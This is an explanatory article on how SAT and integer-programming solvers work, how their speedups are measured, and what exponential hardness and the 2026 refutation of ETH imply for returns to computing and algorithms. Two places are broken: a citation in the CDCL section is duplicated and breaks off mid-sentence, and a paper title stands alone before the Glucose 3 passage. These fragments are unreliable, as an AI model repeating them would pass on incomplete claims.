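# Progress in SAT and integer-programming solvers, and what it suggests about returns to research

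## What SAT and integer-programming solvers do and how their speed is measured

SAT solvers and integer-programming solvers are general-purpose programs that search very large sets of combinations for one that meets stated conditions. The user writes the conditions in a standard format, as a logical formula for a SAT solver or as linear inequalities for an integer-programming solver. The solver returns a combination that satisfies them or a proof that none exists. Engineers use SAT solvers to check chip designs, and planners use integer-programming solvers to draw up staff rosters and delivery routes.

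Both kinds of solver have improved greatly. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) estimates that integer-programming solvers became about a thousand times faster between roughly 2001 and 2020, counting gains from both hardware and algorithms. *Last fifty years of integer linear programming* (Clautiaux and Ljubić, 2025) describes solvers that need only seconds for problems that were out of reach a decade ago. But they still cannot solve some problems short enough to print on a single page.

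In the market split problem, a company wants to divide its retailers between two divisions so that each division serves half of the demand for every product. Each retailer is one yes-or-no choice. With 7 products and 60 retailers, the commercial solver Gurobi took between 4 and 53 minutes on average, depending on how large the demand figures were. With 8 products and 70 retailers, it ran out of memory every time on a machine with 480 gigabytes (Kempke and Koch 2025, *GPU accelerated variant of Schroeppel-Shamir's algorithm for solving the market split problem*). The maintainers of MIPLIB, the standard public library of integer-programming test problems, did not record an optimal solution to one of its instances of that size until 2024.

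The difficulty comes partly from the general-purpose method. Wassermann (2025), in *Solving the Market Split Problem with Lattice Enumeration*, solved test instances with up to 14 products and 130 retailers on an ordinary computer, using a specialised technique that turns the equations into a search for short vectors in a regular grid of points. General solvers have become a thousand times faster but still get stuck on this problem at 70 yes-or-no choices, and a different algorithm raises that limit without removing it. Understanding why requires knowing how the solvers search and what "a thousand times faster" measures.

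### The two problems

Boolean satisfiability (SAT) is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true/false values makes a logical formula true. Solvers take the formula, called an instance, as a list of clauses that must all hold at once. Each clause joins variables, or their negations, with "or". To check a chip design, an engineer writes a formula that is true exactly when some input makes the circuit behave incorrectly. If the formula is satisfiable, the solver returns such an input. A result of "unsatisfiable" means that no such input exists. Froleyks, Heule and colleagues (2021), in *SAT Competition 2020*, count hardware verification and automated planning among the first breakthrough applications. The formulas submitted to the 2020 competition also came from timetabling, cryptography and baseball line-ups.

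A linear program (LP) is the problem of maximizing or minimizing a linear quantity, such as cost, under linear constraints, where the variables may take fractional values. A mixed-integer program (MIP) adds the requirement that some or all variables be whole numbers. Staff scheduling is a typical use. The variables record who works which shift, so they must be whole numbers, and the constraints cover rest periods and minimum staffing. The whole-number requirement makes the problem much harder. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* (Huang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) recounts that LP has methods with guaranteed polynomial running time. MIP and SAT are both NP-hard, and no known method is fast on every instance of either.

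Any SAT instance can be rewritten as a MIP. Each true/false variable becomes a whole number restricted to 0 and 1, and a clause such as (a or not b) becomes the inequality a + (1 − b) ≥ 1. SAT and MIP solvers nevertheless search in quite different ways.

### How a SAT solver searches

Most modern SAT solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). For example, a CDCL solver establishes in a few steps that no choice of values satisfies all four of the clauses (a or b), (a or not b), (not a or c) and (not a or not c).

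At the start, no clause fixes the value of any variable, so the solver guesses, say by setting a to false. It then propagates, which means working out what the guess forces. With a false, the clause (a or b) can hold only if b is true, but (a or not b) can hold only if b is false, so the solver has reached a conflict. It traces the conflict back to these two clauses, which can both hold only if a is true. The solver records this as a new clause, (a), and jumps back to the point before the guess.

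The learned clause forces a to be true without any guessing. Propagation then produces another conflict, because (not a or c) requires c to be true and (not a or not c) requires it to be false. The solver has no guess left to undo, so it reports that the formula is unsatisfiable.

DPLL, the older method from the early 1960s, guesses and propagates in the same way, but after a conflict it goes back to the most recent guess and tries the opposite value without recording anything. If the solver had first guessed values for twenty unrelated variables, DPLL could run into the same two conflicts under each of their 2^20 (about a million) combinations. CDCL would learn the clause (a) once and jump back past all twenty guesses.

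Learned clauses pile up and slow down propagation. Much of the work on SAT solvers has therefore gone into rules of thumb for choosing which variable to guess next, which learned clauses to delete, and when to abandon a line of search and restart. Froleyks and colleagues trace families of solvers that differ mainly in these rules.

The step that merged two clauses into (a) is called resolution, and a CDCL run that ends in "unsatisfiable" amounts to a proof built from such steps. *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers*, *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* (2026)

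If every resolution proof for a formula is long, every CDCL run on it is long too. The standard example is pigeonhole formulas, which state that every pigeon can have its own hole even when there are more pigeons than holes. This is obviously false, but *Solving SAT By Computing A Stable Set Of Points In Clusters* (2025) recounts that the logician Armin Haken proved the formulas' resolution proofs are exponentially long. Pigeonhole formulas are hard for SAT solvers in roughly the way that market split problems are hard for Gurobi.

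### How an integer-programming solver searches

MIP solvers rely on branch and bound, which splits a problem into parts and discards any part that cannot beat the best answer found so far. A small problem that illustrates the method is to maximise 5x + 4y subject to 6x + 4y ≤ 24 and x + 2y ≤ 6, where x and y are non-negative whole numbers.

The solver first drops the whole-number requirement and solves the resulting LP. The optimum is 21, at x = 3 and y = 1.5. This point is not an acceptable answer because y is not a whole number, but it gives a bound: no whole-number solution can be worth more than 21. Rounding y up to 2 breaks the constraint 6x + 4y ≤ 24, and rounding it down to 1 gives a solution worth only 19, which is not the best possible.

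So the solver branches on y, which must be either at most 1 or at least 2. With y at least 2, the LP optimum is 18 at (2, 2), a whole-number point and the best answer so far. With y at most 1, the LP optimum is 20⅔ at (3⅓, 1). This part may still contain a whole-number point better than 18, so the solver splits it on x. With x at most 3, the optimum is 19 at (3, 1), and with x at least 4, it is 20 at (4, 0). Both are whole-number points, so no further splits are needed, and the solver returns 20 after solving five LPs.

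Three additions make this practical on large problems, and each has a visible effect even here.

Presolving simplifies the problem before the search begins. A solver can work out from the constraints alone that x is at most 4 and y at most 3. On real models, it uses the same kind of reasoning to remove redundant constraints and variables.

Cutting planes are extra constraints that exclude fractional points without excluding any whole-number solution. Adding one eighth of the constraint 6x + 4y ≤ 24 to one quarter of x + 2y ≤ 6 gives x + y ≤ 4.5. Since x and y are whole, x + y must be at most 4. With that constraint added, the LP optimum is 20 at (4, 0), and the solver finishes without branching. Huang and colleagues describe an experiment by Bixby and Rothberg, who switched off one family of cuts at a time. Removing Gomory's mixed-integer cuts, the oldest family, hurt performance the most.

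Heuristics look for good solutions early. If one had found (4, 0), which has a value of 20, at the outset, the solver would have needed only three LPs. It could have discarded the part with y at most 1 immediately, because that part's bound is 20⅔ and 5x + 4y is always a whole number when x and y are, so no solution there can exceed 20.

The example also shows why market split is so hard to solve. Its objective is the total deviation from the target split, and an LP, which allows fractions, can usually meet every target exactly. Kempke and Koch note that a vast number of LP solutions have a deviation of zero. The bound stays at zero deep into the search, so the solver can discard very little.

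### What the measures count

Comparisons of solvers use a time limit because some runs would otherwise go on for years. Solvers in the main track of the 2026 SAT Competition had 5,000 seconds and 32 gigabytes of memory for each formula, according to the rules on the competition's *Competition Tracks* page. The simplest measure is the number of instances solved within the limit. The winning sequential solver in 2026 solved 276, according to the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026).

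Solver results depend on what counts as "solved". In the competition's main track, a solver must support each answer with either values that satisfy the formula or a proof that none exist, which a separate program can check. In 2020 the organisers disqualified six of 64 submissions for giving assignments that did not satisfy the formula. For market split, Wassermann counts an instance as solved once the program finds one solution, and by that definition he solves instances with up to 14 products. Finding every solution was feasible only up to 9 products.

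Nor does a run that hits the limit say anything about the answer. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*

A 2026 paper tested the solver Glucose 3 on 404 formulas. With a budget of one million conflicts, the solver left 46 undecided. With 300 times that budget, it proved 44 of those unsatisfiable and left two undecided. The other 358 formulas got the same verdict under both budgets.

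Counts of solved instances don't measure how quickly a solver finishes them, so researchers also compute the speedup on each instance (the old running time divided by the new one) and average over instances. The result depends heavily on the kind of average. Koch and colleagues list nine selected MIP instances on which the combined speedup from new software and new hardware ranges from 33 to 43,725. The ordinary average of the nine is about 6,840, and nearly all of it comes from two instances. The geometric mean, which multiplies the nine numbers and takes the ninth root, is about 565. Because a few extreme instances can dominate the ordinary average, studies usually report the geometric mean. They often use a "shifted" version that first adds a constant to every running time, so that differences of a fraction of a second on trivial instances have little effect.

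Competition organisers tend to prefer a single score that covers both speed and the number of instances solved. PAR-2 is the average running time over all instances, with each unsolved instance counted as twice the time limit, so lower is better. It can rank a solver above one that solved more instances. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winning parallel solver on satisfiable formulas solved 171 instances and the third-placed solver 172, but the winner was faster on average. In 2026, the organisers of PB26, a competition for solvers of linear constraints over yes-or-no variables, made PAR-2 their main ranking and demoted the count of definitive answers to a secondary one.

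Another measure is the virtual best solver, an imaginary program that picks the fastest real solver for each instance. In the main track of the 2020 competition, the best single entry solved 264 of 400 formulas, while the virtual best solver, drawing on all 48 entries, solved 316. Nobody can run such a program, since that would require knowing in advance which solver will be fastest. It is still a sensible way to describe the state of the field at a given date, provided it is compared with another virtual best solver. Comparing it with a single program would mix up progress over time with the advantage of choosing among many solvers.

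### How unsolved instances change the result

Suppose an old and a new solver run on three instances. The new solver cuts the time on instance A from 100 seconds to 20, a speedup of 5, and on instance B from 1,200 seconds to 60, a speedup of 20. It finishes instance C in 45 seconds, while the old solver has not finished after 24 hours, so the speedup on C is known only to be more than 1,920. These results don't give a single figure for how much faster the new solver is.

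| Treatment of instance C | Time charged to the old solver | Geometric mean speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | none | 10 |
| One-hour limit, counted at the limit | 3,600 s | 20 |
| One-hour limit, counted at twice the limit | 7,200 s | 25 |
| One-hour limit, counted at ten times the limit | 36,000 s | 43 |
| 24-hour limit, counted at the limit | 86,400 s | 58 |
| 24-hour limit, counted at ten times the limit | 864,000 s | 124 |

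The solvers are the same in every row. With a one-hour limit, dividing one PAR-2 score by the other would give another different figure, 68, because instance C dominates an ordinary average of the three instances.

The same thing happens with real data. On the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark, Koch and colleagues found an apparent speedup factor of 37 when they set a one-hour limit and counted each unsolved instance as taking one hour. Extending the limit to 24 hours raised the factor to 335, and counting unsolved instances at a hundred times the 24-hour limit raised it to 8,125. They concluded that it is sounder to report separately the speedup on instances that both generations of solver can solve and the share of instances that only the newer generation can solve.

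Leaving out the instances that the old solver could not finish is the better practice, but it understates progress because those are the instances where progress was greatest. The measured speedup also depends on the choice of test problems, and it rises as more of the easy instances are dropped. People tend to submit an instance to a library because it gave them trouble, but practitioners avoid writing models that current solvers cannot handle, so libraries contain too few of those.

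### Speed, share solved and solvable size

A solver's improvement can be measured by its speed on a fixed instance, the share of a benchmark it solves within the time limit, or its solvable size, which is the largest instance of a given family it can solve with a given amount of computing. A large change in one measure does not necessarily mean a large change in another.

Koch and colleagues summarise a comparison by Andrea Lodi of the 1991 and 2007 versions of the commercial solver CPLEX. The geometric mean speedup between them was 67.9-fold, and the share of 1,852 MIPs solved within 30,000 seconds on the same hardware rose from 15.0% to 67.1%. Neither figure can be calculated from the other. A tenfold speedup on every instance adds only the instances that previously took between one and ten times the time limit, so the gain in share depends on how many instances fall in that range.

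Measuring solvable size requires a family of problems in graded sizes, such as market split. Kempke and Koch compared published running times from 1998 with current ones. In 1998, branch and bound took 2,272 seconds on an instance with 30 yes-or-no variables. Gurobi now takes 0.7 seconds at that size, which is more than 3,000 times faster. It takes 1,086 seconds with 60 variables, so the size solvable in a similar time has grown from 30 variables to 60. The comparison is rough because the hardware changed along with the software, and because the newer instances were all built to have a solution, which lets a solver stop as soon as it finds one.

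Whether that is a small gain depends on how problem size is measured. The largest solvable problem has twice as many retailers as before, but the number of possible combinations has grown from about a billion to about a billion billion.

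## What exponential worst-case hardness implies about the value of faster computing

When running time grows exponentially with the number of variables, large gains in speed allow only small gains in the size of problem that can be solved, as happened with market split. Simple algebra gives the relationship between the two gains. Complexity theory addresses whether this relationship limits every possible algorithm, and the accepted answer changed in October 2026.

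### How much size a speedup buys

Suppose a solver needs time c·bⁿ on the hardest instances with n variables. The constant c reflects the machine and the cost of each step, and b is the factor by which one more variable multiplies the time. With a time budget T, the largest solvable size is the n at which c·bⁿ = T, so

n = ln(T/c) / ln b.

A speedup of k has the same effect as a budget of kT. Since ln(kT/c) = ln k + ln(T/c), the solvable size rises by

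ln k / ln b.

The number of variables gained from a speedup does not depend on how many the solver could already handle. A thousandfold speedup adds the same number to a solver that could manage 50 variables as to one that could manage 5,000.

Trying every combination of n yes-or-no choices takes time proportional to 2^n, so a thousandfold speedup adds about 10 variables to the largest problem that can be solved in a given time. For 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which no clause has more than three variables, the best proven worst-case bound grows as about 1.307^n, and the same speedup adds about 26 variables. A millionfold speedup adds about 20 variables in the first case and 52 in the second.

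If time instead grows as n³, a thousandfold speedup multiplies the solvable size by ten. Some problems fall between cubic and exponential growth, with time exponential in √n. For these, the same speedup adds about 10 to √n. Many of them concern points on a map or networks that can be drawn on a flat surface without crossing lines. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) lists finding the shortest tour through n points in the plane as one example.

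| Running time grows like | From 100, a thousandfold speedup reaches | From 10,000, it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| n³ | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 2^√n | 399 | 12,092 |
| 1.307ⁿ | 126 | 10,026 |
| 2ⁿ | 110 | 10,010 |

If computing power doubles every two years, ln k grows linearly with time, and so does the solvable size. The size rises by one variable every two years at base 2 and by about 2.6 at base 1.307. Over twenty years, computing power grows by a factor of about a thousand, which adds the same 10 or 26 variables as before. Under the n³ law, the solvable size would grow exponentially, multiplying by ten over the same twenty years.

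Returns to computing are logarithmic in the worst case, meaning that computing must grow exponentially for the size of solvable problems to grow linearly. If running time grows as 1.307^n, where n is the number of variables, going from 100 variables to 200 takes about 400 billion times as much computing.

### What a lower base is worth

If c stays the same, an algorithm that lowers b instead multiplies the solvable size n, because ln b divides the whole expression for n. Lowering b from 2 to 1.307 multiplies n by ln 2 / ln 1.307, or about 2.6. A budget that reaches 50 variables by exhaustive search would then reach 129. Reaching 129 with faster machines alone would take about 79 doublings of speed, or nearly 160 years at one doubling every two years.

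The speedup from a lower base also depends on the size of the instance. Here it is (2/1.307)ⁿ, which is about 5,000 at 20 variables and 1.7 billion at 50. Faster steps lower c, which gives the same speedup at every size. So if a new solver's advantage over an old one grows steadily with instance size within one family, the base has probably fallen. This dependence on size is one reason a single average speedup describes algorithmic progress badly.

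Large reductions in the base are rare, though. The 1.307 comes from PPSZ, an algorithm that Paturi, Pudlák, Saks and Zane presented in 1998. It goes through the variables in random order and guesses each one unless a small group of clauses already forces its value. If a formula has exactly one solution and the guesses so far are right, PPSZ has to guess only about 38.6% of the variables on average, which gives a base of 2^0.386, or about 1.307. For formulas with more solutions, the best bounds stayed higher, starting with Schöning's 1.33334, until *3-SAT Faster and Simpler* (Hertli, 2011) showed that a slightly modified PPSZ reaches 1.30704 on those too. Going from 1.33334 to 1.30704 extends the solvable size by 7%.

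Progress since then has been tiny. Jiang and Cai (2026), in *A Better Analysis For PPSZ For 3-SAT*, lowered the proven base from 1.307031594 to 1.307031578. With the same worst-case time bound, this allows one more variable only once instances have about 22 million variables. These are all randomised algorithms. The best base for deterministic algorithms is 1.32793, according to *New Algorithms for Parity-SAT and Its Bounded-Occurrence Versions* (2026).

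These figures are guarantees for the worst possible formula, not measurements of real solvers, and CDCL solvers do not run PPSZ. The value of b for a particular solver on a particular family of instances has to come from fitted running-time curves.

### What theorists have proved and what they conjecture

The formula assumes exponential growth. The theory of NP-completeness, which most people turn to first to justify that assumption, supports it less than they tend to think.

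P is the class of yes-or-no problems that can be solved quickly, meaning in time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution can be checked quickly. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be quickly translated into it. SAT and 3-SAT were proved NP-complete in the early 1970s. Deciding whether a MIP has a solution at least as good as a given value is also NP-complete. A quick algorithm for 3-SAT would therefore give a quick algorithm for every problem in NP.

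P ≠ NP is the conjecture that no such algorithm exists. Most researchers believe it, but nobody had proved it as of 25 November 2026 (Maier, *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*). The complexity theorist Bill Gasarch believes it partly because many people have tried and failed to solve SAT quickly, but more because success would make all of NP easy at once (*3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!*, Computational Complexity, 2026). Two days before Maier wrote, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of an algebraic relative of the conjecture, VP ≠ VNP. People had treated that problem as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s (Aaronson, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026).

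Even a proof of P ≠ NP would not establish the formula. It would rule out polynomial running times such as n³, but not n^(log n), which grows far more slowly than any exponential. Researchers who wanted to say how hard 3-SAT is therefore had to make a stronger assumption.

The usual assumption is the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It states that for some constant ε > 0, no algorithm solves every 3-SAT formula with n variables in time 2^(εn). In other words, the base b in a running time of b^n cannot come arbitrarily close to 1. The strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH) states that for every ε > 0 there is a k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT, where clauses have up to k variables, in time 2^((1−ε)n). The base must therefore approach 2 as clauses get longer. Under ETH, returns to faster computing on the hardest formulas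 would be logarithmic for every algorithm, including those not yet invented. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) repeats Anthropic's count of more than 800 papers that assumed ETH or something stronger.

Both hypotheses are false. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had found algorithms that solve k-SAT, for any fixed k, in time

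2^O(n log log n / √log n).

The exponent still grows with n, but more slowly than εn for any fixed ε > 0. Lance Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that this also refutes SETH, since SETH implies ETH. Cook (2026) reported in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had an elementary 18-page proof within about a month.

The algorithms count satisfying assignments. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one version with a small example. Five of the eight assignments to x₁, x₂ and x₃ satisfy both (x₁ or x₂) and (x₂ or x₃). Because the clauses share x₂, one cannot count them separately and multiply. The example replaces x₂ in the second clause with the blend (1 − t)·x₂ + t·x₃, which leaves the formula unchanged at t = 0. At t = 1 the second clause contains only x₃, so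 the formula splits and the count is 3 × 1 = 3. The count is linear in t with slope −2, so going back from t = 1 to t = 0 gives 3 + 2 = 5, the original count. The full algorithm does this with polynomials of much higher degree, and its formulas split into groups of variables that still affect one another through a few summary numbers. The hard part is limiting the computation needed for three tasks at once: counting within each group, going through the possible values of the summaries, and computing the slopes.

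### What the refutation changes for the formula

OpenAI's claimed refutation of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) changes nothing for any formula that a computer could ever store. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the algorithm behind OpenAI's main bound is exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. The observable universe has roughly 2^266 atoms. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) improved Anthropic's version and still estimated that it overtakes the best earlier algorithms for general 3-SAT only at about 2^(8.6 billion) variables.

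Better engineering won't close that gap. Majdoddin proved that no algorithm in a broad class that includes Anthropic's can offer a gain on general 3-SAT with fewer than about 2^6,000 variables, judging by the leading term of the running time. For practical purposes, 1.307 is still the best proven base.

The long-run pattern of returns also still holds, although it now rests on a weaker conjecture. Brunner and colleagues propose returning to Stearns and Hunt's 1990 satisfiability hypothesis, which they prove equivalent to the statement that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any fixed ε > 0. The new algorithms are consistent with this, because n log log n / √log n eventually exceeds n^c for every fixed c < 1.

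If the hypothesis is right, the problem size that a computing budget T is guaranteed to solve cannot keep growing faster than (log T)^(1+δ) for any δ > 0. If computing power doubles steadily, the new algorithms would let the solvable size grow in proportion to t·√log t / log log t after t doublings, only slightly faster than linearly. But ETH had looked safe for 27 years, and the evidence for its replacement is much the same, that nobody has found a faster algorithm.

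The new algorithms do not help with every hard problem either. Translating another problem into 3-SAT usually adds variables, and if it adds too many, the saving disappears. Fortnow notes that there is nothing new for Subset Sum, which asks whether some of a list of numbers add up to a target, or for the travelling salesman problem. The best algorithms for these two problems still take roughly 2^(n/2) and 2ⁿ steps respectively. Market split with a single product is a Subset Sum problem.

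*Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) has a similar list. Vertex Cover and Independent Set, two standard graph problems, now have subexponential algorithms. Variants in which the chosen nodes must be connected have none so far, because the natural encoding of connectivity uses about n log n variables. Brunner and colleagues report that nobody has ruled out a worst-case base of 2 for SAT with clauses of unlimited length, which is the form solvers accept.

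### Why practical instances can be much easier

If running time grows as 1.307^n, where n is the number of variables, a formula with 1,000 variables could take about 10^116 steps. Yet CDCL solvers routinely handle industrial formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables. This is consistent with the theory, which concerns the worst formula of each size. Some practical instances do take solvers exponential time, according to lecture notes from MIT.

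The usual explanation is hidden structure, meaning regularities in an instance that are not apparent from its size. For example, a formula that describes a chip reflects the chip's layout. Its variables tend to fall into clusters, with most clauses linking variables in the same cluster. Researchers call this pattern community structure. Two other kinds of structure come with a running-time guarantee.

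A backdoor is a set of variables that, once the solver has fixed their values, leaves a formula that simple reasoning such as propagation can settle. In a strong backdoor this works for every choice of values, so a solver that knows a strong backdoor of s variables needs at most 2^s quick checks. Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman introduced the idea in 2003 and reported a backdoor of 12 variables in a logistics formula with 6,783. It was a weaker kind, in which at least one choice of values has to work, but a solver could still try all 4,096 choices quickly.

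But the set is hard to find. There are about 10^37 ways to pick 12 variables out of 6,783, so a solver depends on its rules of thumb to find good sets.

Two variables in a formula are linked if they share a clause, and treewidth measures how close the resulting network is to a tree. To define it, the variables are placed in overlapping groups arranged in a tree, so that each clause fits inside some group and the groups containing any given variable are connected. The treewidth w is one less than the size of the largest group, in the arrangement that makes that group smallest. A chain of clauses (x₁ or x₂), (x₂ or x₃) and so on has treewidth 1, however long it is. An algorithm that works through the tree one group at a time takes time roughly proportional to 2^w times the number of groups. Flat networks have a treewidth of at most about √n, which gives the 2^√n row of the table. In large random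 3-SAT formulas of the hard kind, treewidth grows in proportion to n, as Dias and Lima recount, so the time bound is exponential in n and no longer useful.

With structure of this kind, the formula for added size applies to the size of the backdoor, s, rather than to the number of variables, n. If time grows as 2^s, a thousandfold speedup adds about 10 to s, and the effect on n depends on how s and n are related. If every formula in some family had a backdoor as small, relative to its size, as the logistics one, raising s from 12 to 22 would raise n from 6,783 to about 12,400. Returns would still be logarithmic, but each doubling of computing would add hundreds of variables, compared with one under exhaustive search.

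Treewidth and backdoor size are of limited use for predicting real running times. Low treewidth guarantees that an instance is easy for the right algorithm, but high treewidth is a poor sign of difficulty, since CDCL often solves formulas of treewidth w for which 2^w is astronomically large. Computing the exact treewidth or the smallest backdoor is also NP-hard. So for now it is easier to explain why a solved formula was easy than to predict that a new one will be.

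Size is no better a guide. Market split defeats Gurobi at 70 variables.

### A limit that belongs to a method

Some exponential barriers can be proved without relying on a conjecture, because they apply to one way of reasoning rather than to the problem itself. The pigeonhole formulas are the standard example. One such formula states that 11 pigeons fit into 10 holes with no sharing. It has 110 variables, one for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole. Eleven clauses require each pigeon to have a hole, and another 550 prevent any two pigeons from sharing one.

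By Haken's theorem, resolution proofs of the pigeonhole formulas grow exponentially with the number of holes. A plain CDCL solver's runs are resolution proofs, so a given increase in machine speed lets it handle only a fixed number of extra holes, and no rule for choosing variables or restarting can avoid this exponential growth.

Integer programming avoids this problem with cutting planes. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ each be 1 if pigeon 1, 2 or 3, respectively, is in a certain hole, and 0 otherwise. The pairwise rules are x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, x₁ + x₃ ≤ 1 and x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1. Adding them gives 2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) ≤ 3, and dividing by 2 gives x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1.5. The left side is a whole number, so it is at most 1.

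Repeating the step with one more pigeon each time shows that each hole contains at most one of the 11 pigeons. Summing over the 10 holes gives at most 10 placed pigeons, but the first 11 clauses require at least 11. The number of steps grows only as a power of the number of holes. Resolution also has short proofs if it can introduce new variables as abbreviations, and solvers that detect symmetry can exploit the fact that the pigeons are interchangeable.

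Nobody knows of a proof system with short proofs for every unsatisfiable formula, and most theorists doubt that one exists.

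## Old and new SAT solvers run on the same problems

Running old and new solvers on the same formulas, on both old and new machines, shows directly how much real solvers have gained from faster machines and how much from better algorithms. Worst-case theory gives no estimate of either. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) made this comparison in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, with solvers up to 16 years apart and machines 20 years apart.

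### New machines against new solvers

The old solvers were Jerusat, siege and Forklift, all from 2003. The new ones were Glucose, from 2016; MapleSat19, which won the 2019 competition; and CaDiCaL, which came second. All six use CDCL. The old machine was a 467 MHz Pentium III from 1999, the oldest available to the group that could run a current operating system and modern solvers. The new one was a 2.6 GHz Intel Xeon from 2019. Each solver ran on 200 formulas, which other researchers had sampled from competitions of around 2010. On both machines, it had 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory per formula.

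| Formulas solved, out of 200 | Machine of 1999 | Machine of 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Jerusat (2003) | 38 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 43 | 96 |
| Forklift (2003) | 43 | 105 |
| Average of the old solvers | 41 | 91 |
| Virtual best of the old solvers | 53 | 134 |
| Glucose (2016) | 105 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 100 | 184 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 72 | 187 |
| Average of the new solvers | 92 | 186 |
| Virtual best of the new solvers | 124 | 198 |

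The old solvers solved an average of 41 formulas on the old machine and 91 on the new one. New solvers on the old machine averaged 92. By this measure, two decades of hardware progress and about 16 years of work on algorithms produced almost the same improvement. The best old solver on the new machine and the best new solver on the old machine each solved 105.

The virtual best solver reverses the order, solving 134 instances with the old solvers on the new machine and 124 with the new solvers on the old one. The old solvers overlapped less in what they could solve, so pooling them helped more. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms have mattered at least as much as hardware, which is fair given how close the counts are. But *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues, 2023) cites the same experiment as evidence that algorithmic progress "dominates", which the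 counts do not support.

Neither the new solvers alone nor the new machine alone came close to the 186 formulas that new solvers averaged on the new machine. New solvers solved 51 more formulas than old ones on the old machine and 96 more on the new one. Switching to the new machine added 49 formulas for the old solvers and 94 for the new ones. So no fixed share of the progress can be attributed to hardware.

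Part of this surplus may come from the choice of formulas. Their difficulty follows a bell curve, with most formulas in the middle, so a second improvement can make more of them solvable than the first did. That probably isn't the whole explanation. If each change had moved the solvers a fixed distance along such a curve, regardless of the other change, solvers with both changes would have solved about 73% of the formulas, but they solved 93%.

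Another likely reason is that developers tune solvers on the machines they have. The number of formulas MapleSat19 solved was within one of Glucose's total on the new machine, but 33 lower on the old one. Fichte and colleagues saw no sign that MapleSat19 had run out of memory. They suspect it did worse on the old machine because its data structures rely on large caches (the fast memory next to the processor) and its rules for learning and restarting suit modern machines.

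The near tie also depends on which old solvers take part. In the first version of the paper, from August 2020, Fichte and colleagues used Grasp, zChaff and siege. These averaged 80 formulas on the new machine, against 94 for new solvers on the old machine. Some of the answers were wrong, however. Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) consider the experiment bogus. In *The SAT Museum*, they describe an unsatisfiable formula that both zChaff and Grasp reported as satisfiable, zChaff within a tenth of a second.

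They argued that correcting such errors would make the new solvers look much better. The revised version, which supplies the figures in the table, checked the answers and replaced Grasp and zChaff with sounder solvers of the same period. The replacements were also stronger, so the new solvers' lead instead shrank from 14 formulas to fewer than two.

### Faster hardware with a weak algorithm

All six solvers in the main comparison already had clause learning. To see how much the new machine helps older methods, Fichte and colleagues also ran a set of solvers by the computer scientist Donald Knuth. He wrote them in the same plain style, without tricks for particular hardware, so the differences between them come mostly from the algorithms. One uses DPLL and another uses CDCL. A third adds look-ahead to DPLL, so before each guess it tries several variables to see which one simplifies the formula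 most. Each can run with or without a preprocessor that simplifies the formula first.

| Knuth's solvers: formulas solved, out of 200 | Machine of 1999 | Machine of 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| DPLL | 6 | 6 |
| DPLL with preprocessor | 12 | 12 |
| Look-ahead | 16 | 19 |
| Look-ahead with preprocessor | 16 | 23 |
| CDCL | 30 | 98 |
| CDCL with preprocessor | 36 | 111 |

Plain DPLL must have run faster on hardware twenty years newer, but within the time limit it still solved none of the 194 formulas it had failed on before. Adding the preprocessor on the old machine doubled the number of formulas it solved.

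The expression ln k / ln b makes this less surprising. If each extra variable doubles the running time, a machine 20 times as fast can handle only about four more variables in the same time. Competition formulas often differ by thousands of variables, so the easiest unsolved formula may well still be too hard to solve. For CDCL, 68 formulas were close enough to the old limit that it could solve them on the new machine.

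There is also a theoretical reason for the difference. CDCL reuses the clauses it learns, so its proofs of unsatisfiability can be exponentially shorter than DPLL's, as Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues explain. On formulas where this happens, no realistic increase in machine speed makes up for the lack of clause learning.

Better algorithms also helped more on the faster machine. Switching from DPLL to CDCL increased the number of formulas solved by 24 under 1999 conditions and by 92 under 2019 conditions.

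DPLL's zero gain from the new machine is partly due to the test set. The formulas come from competitions in which CDCL solvers were already dominant, so few are likely to be only slightly too hard for DPLL. On a series of small random formulas, a common test for DPLL solvers in the 1990s, the new machine would probably have let DPLL solve formulas with a few more variables. Still, two real solvers without modern clause learning gained almost as little as Knuth's. Satz, from 1998, went from solving 7 formulas to 9, and SATO, from 2000, went from 17 to 19.

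### Thirty years of winners on one cluster

Biere and colleagues covered a longer period. They collected winners of the SAT competitions since 1992, added a few historically important solvers such as Grasp, and ran them all on the same hardware, a cluster with processors from 2016. Each run had a limit of 5,000 seconds and 127 gigabytes of memory.

Much of the work was repairing old solvers. Several had a built-in maximum clause length and silently cut off anything longer, so they solved the wrong formula. The patches run to nearly 10,000 lines, according to *30 Years of Faster and Faster SAT Solving* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2024). After the repairs, no two solvers contradicted each other on any of the six competition sets in the original study.

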